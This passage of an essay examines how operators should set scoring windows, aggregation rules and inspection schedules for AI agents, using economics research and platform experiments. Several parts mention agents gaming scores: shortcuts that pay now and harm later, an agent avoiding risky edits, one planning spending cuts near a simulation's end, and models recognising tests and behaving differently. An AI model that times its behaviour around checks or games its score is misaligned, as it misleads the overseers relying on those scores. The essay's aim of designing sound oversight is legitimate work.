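If the shortcut earns the agent 1 immediately and eventually costs 3, its expected score is 1 − 3 × (1 − e^(−W/30)). That is positive in any window under about 12 days, so the best policy takes the shortcut if the operator watches for a week and avoids it if the operator watches for a fortnight. The break-even point depends heavily on the cost:

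| Eventual cost of a shortcut that gains 1 | Window in which it stops paying |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 days |
| 3 | 12 days |
| 1.5 | 33 days |
| 1.1 | 72 days |

A fairly short window is enough to discourage very harmful shortcuts. The shortcuts that take a long window to discourage do only slightly more harm than good, and an operator may decide that preventing some of them isn't worth the wait.

The average delay can be misleading, though. If 80% of harms surface after 10 days on average and the other 20% after 110 days, the overall average is still 30 days, but a 7-day window now counts 41% of the harm and a 90-day window 91%. Some harms also have a minimum delay. If customers can cancel only once a year, a 90-day window may count no cancellations. Past records help estimate delays, but they make them look shorter than they are because the slowest problems from recent months have not surfaced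 yet.

### Counting from each action

If the window closes on a fixed date, the operator follows late actions for less time than early ones. In a 90-day quarter, the shortcut that causes a harm of 3 still raises the agent's score if the agent takes it in the last 12 days. If shortcuts are spread evenly over the quarter, the score includes only 68% of their harm, compared with 95% if the operator follows each one for 90 days.

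The simplest fix is to separate the work period from the follow-up period. The agent earns credit for work done up to day 90, and the operator keeps recording the consequences until day 180. If the operator can't wait that long, it can use terminal value in place of the results from the missing days.

Discounting can undo the benefit of a long follow-up. With an effective horizon of H days, harm that appears after an exponentially distributed delay averaging 30 days keeps about H/(H + 30) of its weight. A shortcut that gains 1 point immediately and loses 3 points through this delayed harm therefore has a positive discounted return whenever H is below 15 days, no matter how long the operator tracks outcomes.

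### What waiting costs

Long windows slow learning. An operator that waits 90 days for results before changing the agent gets about four rounds of improvement a year, compared with 52 if it waits a week. Releasing new versions in the meantime would mean learning from data produced by older versions, a problem Cursor limits with its five-hour cycle.

Longer windows can also add noise. Suppose one version of an agent avoids a single loss of 5 in its first week, and unrelated daily fluctuations have a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation of the total is then 5.3 over a week and 19 over 90 days, so detecting the same difference over 90 days takes about 13 times as many runs. If the better version instead gains a little every day, a longer window helps, because the gain grows in proportion to the window and the noise grows only with its square root.

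A longer window also makes it harder to tell which outcomes the agent caused. Over three months, colleagues change the code, prices move and customers leave for reasons unrelated to the agent. A randomised comparison between two versions of the agent solves most of this problem, but only if neither version changes during the test.

*Only Time Will Tell* (Inderst and Opp, 2019) studies the same trade-off in employment, where an employer can pay for an action now or wait for more evidence about it. The full history of results never becomes less informative as it grows, so the only reason to stop waiting is the cost of delay. If the worker is indifferent to risk, the best contract pays on at most two dates.

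One of their examples shows how early results can be misleading. An action with short-term benefits succeeds half the time in every period, while the action the employer wants starts badly and improves. With one choice of numbers, the better action succeeds 20% of the time in the first period, 49% in the third and 89% in the tenth. An employer who paid for success in the first three periods would reward the worse action.

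### How often short tests mislead

Online platforms have a lot of experience with this problem because they run thousands of short experiments on changes meant to last for years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The platforms' experiments typically last from 3 days to 3 months. Most participants thought it is rare for a change to help in the short run but hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

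The exceptions tend to involve quality and pricing. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking system, including those aimed at clickbait. After a month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years its activity was lower than normal. When YouTube gave less prominence to videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

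The size of an effect can also change a lot over time, even when its direction doesn't. A Pinterest feature raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and 2.5% later. At Pandora, an internet radio service, a change in advertising could have more than twice the effect after a year that it had after two months.

These results are reassuring about ordinary product changes, but much less so about an agent trained on the short-run score. People proposed most of the changes for reasons other than raising the score, whereas training selects for whatever raises it, including the rare actions that help now and hurt later. One workshop participant described a similar problem with human teams. If activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises activity on day 7 but means it no longer predicts activity on day 60 well.

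The evidence on reversals also has gaps. Teams usually stop tests early when the effects are very large, so long tests mostly cover mild changes. Sigerson and colleagues say systematic public evidence is scarce.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

An operator can act sooner if early results predict late ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give a method for combining several early results, called surrogates, into one prediction. Let S be the early results, X the facts known beforehand and Y the late outcome. Older records, which contain all three, supply the index:

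index(s, x) = average of Y in past cases where S = s and X = x

The operator then runs a short randomised test and calculates

long-term effect ≈ average index with the new agent − average index with the old agent

Suppose past software projects show that each bug reported in the first week predicts four hours of repairs over 90 days, and each edit reversed in that week predicts two. If a new coding agent causes, on average, one fewer bug but half a reversal more per project, the predicted saving is 4 − 1 = 3 hours of repairs per project.

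Besides a fair comparison between the two agents, the method needs two assumptions. Surrogacy means the agent affects the late outcome only in ways that show up in the early results. Comparability means early results predict late ones in the new test as they did in the older records. Athey and colleagues show that we can't tell from the short test and the older records whether these assumptions hold.

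The method worked well for a job-training programme in Riverside, California. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and predicted them using data from three other places in the state. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments were enough to come close to the actual effect over nine years. The standard errors for mean employment were 35% smaller than those from waiting for the long-term results, because the prediction leaves out later changes unrelated to the early results.

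In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), early revenue was a less useful guide than a surrogate index. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months, but policies chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

Surrogacy fails when a new action raises the early result through a different mechanism. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on informative adverts predict purchases because interested people click. Clickbait also gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks would overestimate sales. Adding time spent on the website to the index reduces the error but may not remove it.

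A hidden common cause can also bias the index, a problem that *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to correct. For example, careful programmers may write more tests and make fewer mistakes. The number of tests would then predict fewer bugs even if the tests did nothing, and an agent could raise its index by writing useless ones.

For these reasons, an index seems safer for choosing between versions of an agent than as a training reward. It also needs checking against some real long-term results. The platform experts agreed that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, though even a few such experiments can reveal a lot. They also found simple measures hard to beat, such as the early value of the outcome they cared about. An index built for one kind of change can fail for another, so it is sensible to recheck it after retraining an agent.

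### Spotify's impatient bandits

Spotify had to recommend new podcasts before it knew which ones people would keep listening to. It measured lasting interest by counting the days a listener returned to a show over about two months, so no new show had a complete score until it was 60 days old.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that updates its estimate of each show every day as partial results arrive. The method learns from older shows how listening in the first days relates to listening later, and it tracks how uncertain each estimate is. According to an earlier paper on the method, *Impatient Bandits* (2023), eight days of data from enough listeners explain half of the variation between shows in lasting interest, and a month explains 95%.

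In simulations with real listening data, an algorithm that used only whether people came back on the second day kept making poor choices. One that waited for the full 60 days did about as badly until the first complete scores arrived. The impatient method, which combines early results with what it learned from older shows, did almost as well as a hypothetical algorithm given all 60 days of data at once. But it lost most of its advantage without what it had learned from older shows, so an operator needs some complete long-term histories before using early results this way.

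Spotify then ran a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users, comparing the new method with one that waited for complete scores.

| Change per recommendation shown | Recent shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners who tried the show | Up nearly 30% | Down slightly |
| Days of listening over 60 days | Up over 50% | Up 7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | Up over 50% | Up over 10% |

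Spotify later adopted the method for all users. The result is strong evidence that partial results can speed up learning about a distant outcome. But the method only had to estimate how good each podcast was. An agent in training also changes in response to the estimate, so it could learn to produce good early signs without the later outcome.

### Scores without thresholds

How results are added up matters as well as when they arrive. A pass mark or a monthly target makes the value of one more success depend on how close the agent is to reaching it. Suppose a support agent gets 500 points if it resolves 1,000 cases in a month and none otherwise. Only the thousandth case adds to its score. If each case earns half a point instead, the agent has the same reason to resolve the next one on any day of the month.

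*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) gives conditions under which this kind of linear rule is the best way to pay employees. The worker sees results as they come in and can adjust their effort, is paid at the end, and has an attitude to risk that doesn't change with wealth. The cost of effort is equivalent to a sum of money. Under these conditions, the best contract pays a fixed amount plus a constant rate for each success, whenever it happens, and the worker puts in the same effort throughout.

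A worker who can see their own progress can exploit a more complicated rule, as the salespeople in Oyer's study seem to have done with annual targets. Georgiadis (2022) adds in *Contracting with Moral Hazard* that a salesperson with a quota may stop working after reaching it or falling too far behind.

A linear rule gives the agent no reason to move work across a threshold, but it can't correct for harm that the score leaves out. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, discusses the scandal at Wells Fargo, which measured branch managers' sales daily. Some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, but it later paid $185 million in penalties and its reputation suffered.

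Holmström advises weakening the reward for easily measured work if that work competes with important work that is hard to measure. For an AI agent, that could mean giving less weight to the number of finished tasks until the operator can measure their quality reasonably well.

### When to inspect

Some faults show up in a score only if someone looks for them. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a regulator that pays to inspect a firm's quality. Inspections inform the regulator and give the firm a reason to maintain its quality. The best inspections come at regular intervals if information matters most, and at random, with the same chance at every moment, if the incentive matters most.

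If inspections are regular, a firm that has just passed one can expect a long time before the next. If the chance of inspection is constant, the next one is always equally likely to come soon. In an earlier version of the paper, Varas and colleagues combine the two aims by having the regulator keep recently inspected firms on a separate list and inspect the others at random.

The best timing also depends on whether the work mainly prevents breakdowns or mainly produces breakthroughs. Suppose a project ends at the first breakdown or breakthrough, and the manager can make one check. The check is either fixed for day 10 or equally likely to fall on day 1 or day 19.

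Suppose that neglecting maintenance brings a 10% chance of a breakdown each day and that diligent maintenance prevents all breakdowns. A neglected project survives until the day-10 check 35% of the time and until the random check 52% of the time. The random check is therefore more likely to find the neglect before a breakdown, and it costs no more when the worker is diligent.

The comparison reverses in research, where checking on a fixed date catches idleness as surely as checking on a random one and costs the manager less. A diligent worker might have a 10% chance of a breakthrough each day, and an idle one none. The idle worker's project never ends, so either check is certain to happen. The diligent worker's project may end before the check, so the manager has to pay for one only 35% of the time with the fixed date, compared with 52% with the random date.

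A real schedule would need more than two possible dates, because a worker who gets through day 1 without a check knows it will come on day 19. A constant daily chance of a check keeps the date unpredictable. But if a check can miss evidence, another one the next day will probably miss it too, so it makes sense to leave a gap before random checks resume.

### Agents that don't want pay or fear dismissal

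These economic models describe people who want money, dislike effort and don't want to lose their jobs. An AI agent may have none of these motives, so the parts about compensation for risk or impatience mostly don't apply. The calculations of which behavior scores highest still apply, as long as the score can affect the agent. Developers can train the agent on the score, use it to choose which version to keep, or tell the agent how they will judge its work. Being told this may be why Fable 5 planned to cut spending near the end of its simulation.

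If the score has no such effect, inspections only inform the operator, and the result from Varas and colleagues would favour regular reviews. But language models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently, so the operator should also look at randomly chosen work that the agent had no reason to think anyone would check.

Rare inspections with severe penalties probably work poorly in training. They can deter a person who understands the threat, but an agent that learns by trial and error has to experience the penalty. Suppose a shortcut gains 1, and the trainer checks 5% of cases and deducts 24 when it finds the shortcut. The shortcut loses 0.2 on average, but it takes about 2,700 uses for that average to be two standard errors below zero. If the trainer checks half the cases and deducts 2.4, the average loss is the same, but it takes only about 144 uses.

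The best frequency of checks may also change over time. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2022) finds that an employer who wants constant effort should use checks that become more precise and less frequent. In that model, bad news leads to immediate dismissal, and workers become more secure in their jobs over time. An AI agent may not value its position, but a similar schedule still makes sense because operators know least about a new version. They could begin with many quick checks, move to fewer and more thorough ones, and start again whenever the model changes.

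### Three deployed agents

The table applies these ideas to three kinds of agent. The choices are inferences from the evidence and calculations above, and an operator should adjust the periods after measuring its own delays.

| | Coding agent | Customer-service agent | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 90 days after each change | 30 days after each case, longer for a sample | Until each position closes, plus years of simulated trading |
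| Aggregation | Average benefit minus repair costs | Average over all cases, with serious harms counted separately | Total profit minus a charge for risk |
| End | Add the estimated cost of future changes | Keep following open cases | Value open positions at what they would sell for |
| Inspection | Random for routine changes, scheduled for rebuilds | Random, every day | Automatic limits, surprise audits and scheduled strategy reviews |

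When a coding agent makes a mistake, a failed test may reveal it within minutes, but code that is hard to change may cause trouble for months. Suppose a quick fix saves two hours now and adds 20 minutes to every later change to that code. With two changes a week, the saving is gone after three weeks, but a one-week score would still favour the quick fix. In the projects that adopted Cursor, the gain in speed had disappeared after two months while the extra complexity remained, which supports a window of at least 90 days.

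The operator doesn't have to wait 90 days to notice a bad version. It can combine reversed edits, bug reports and failed tests from the first week into an early index, then check that index against the 90-day results. At the end of the window, the operator could have a different agent make a set of typical changes to the code and measure how long they take. The set should change each time and stay secret, or the coding agent could learn to prepare only for those changes. Training on sequences of tasks, with earlier work credited for its effect on later tasks, would also reward the agent for keeping the code easy to change.

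Most routine coding resembles maintenance, since a careless change can break something that works. It therefore suits random reviews, in which every merged change has the same chance of being checked. A large rebuild is closer to research, so reviews on agreed dates suit it better. They also let the operator stop a rebuild that isn't working.

Customers can rate a customer-service agent's reply immediately, but a second complaint about the same problem is better evidence that the agent didn't solve it. A thirty-day window should be long enough to include most repeat complaints and, where customers pay monthly, one decision about whether to renew. For customers on annual contracts, the operator could follow a random sample until the next renewal and use early results for the rest.

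The average should include cases that the agent declined, passed to a person or left open. Otherwise the agent could improve its score by avoiding difficult customers, much as Composer learned to avoid risky edits. Each case should stay on the agent's record until its 30 days are up, even if a new month begins, so that the agent gains nothing by closing a case early.

Serious harms need a separate count because an average can hide them. A false promise that costs one customer $5,000 adds only 50 cents to the average loss over 10,000 cases. Customers may not know that the agent misled them, so inspectors should compare its promises with the account records. If 1 reply in 200 contains a false promise, inspectors who check 100 random replies a day have a 95% chance of finding one within six days.

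**Trading agent.** No practical window of live trading is long enough to measure this agent's skill. Suppose it beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 15 points. That advantage would take 36 years to reach two standard errors.

Rare losses make short windows misleading. For example, a strategy might gain 1 in most months but have a 2% chance each month of losing 100. It loses about 1 per month on average, yet it has a 78% chance of avoiding the large loss for a year and a 48% chance of avoiding it for three. Choosing agents by their annual profit would often favour this strategy over one that makes a small profit on average.

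The operator therefore has to rely partly on simulated markets that include crashes, and average the results over many runs, including those that end in bankruptcy. The risk charge could be a fraction of what the current positions would lose in those crashes. Profit should count at a constant rate, without a bonus for reaching an annual target. With such a bonus, an agent just short of the target in December would have the same reason to gamble as the agent in Queue of Cars that was running out of steps.

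Open positions should count at the price a buyer would pay, minus the cost of selling. If they count at the purchase price, the agent can hide a loss by not selling. The operator should value them on unannounced dates, so that the agent can't arrange its holdings to look safe for a known reporting day. Scheduled reviews, however, suit the search for new strategies, where the aim is a breakthrough. Limits on losses should be enforced automatically and kept separate from the score. If exceeding a limit only lowers the agent's score, the agent has reason to exceed it whenever it expects a large enough profit.
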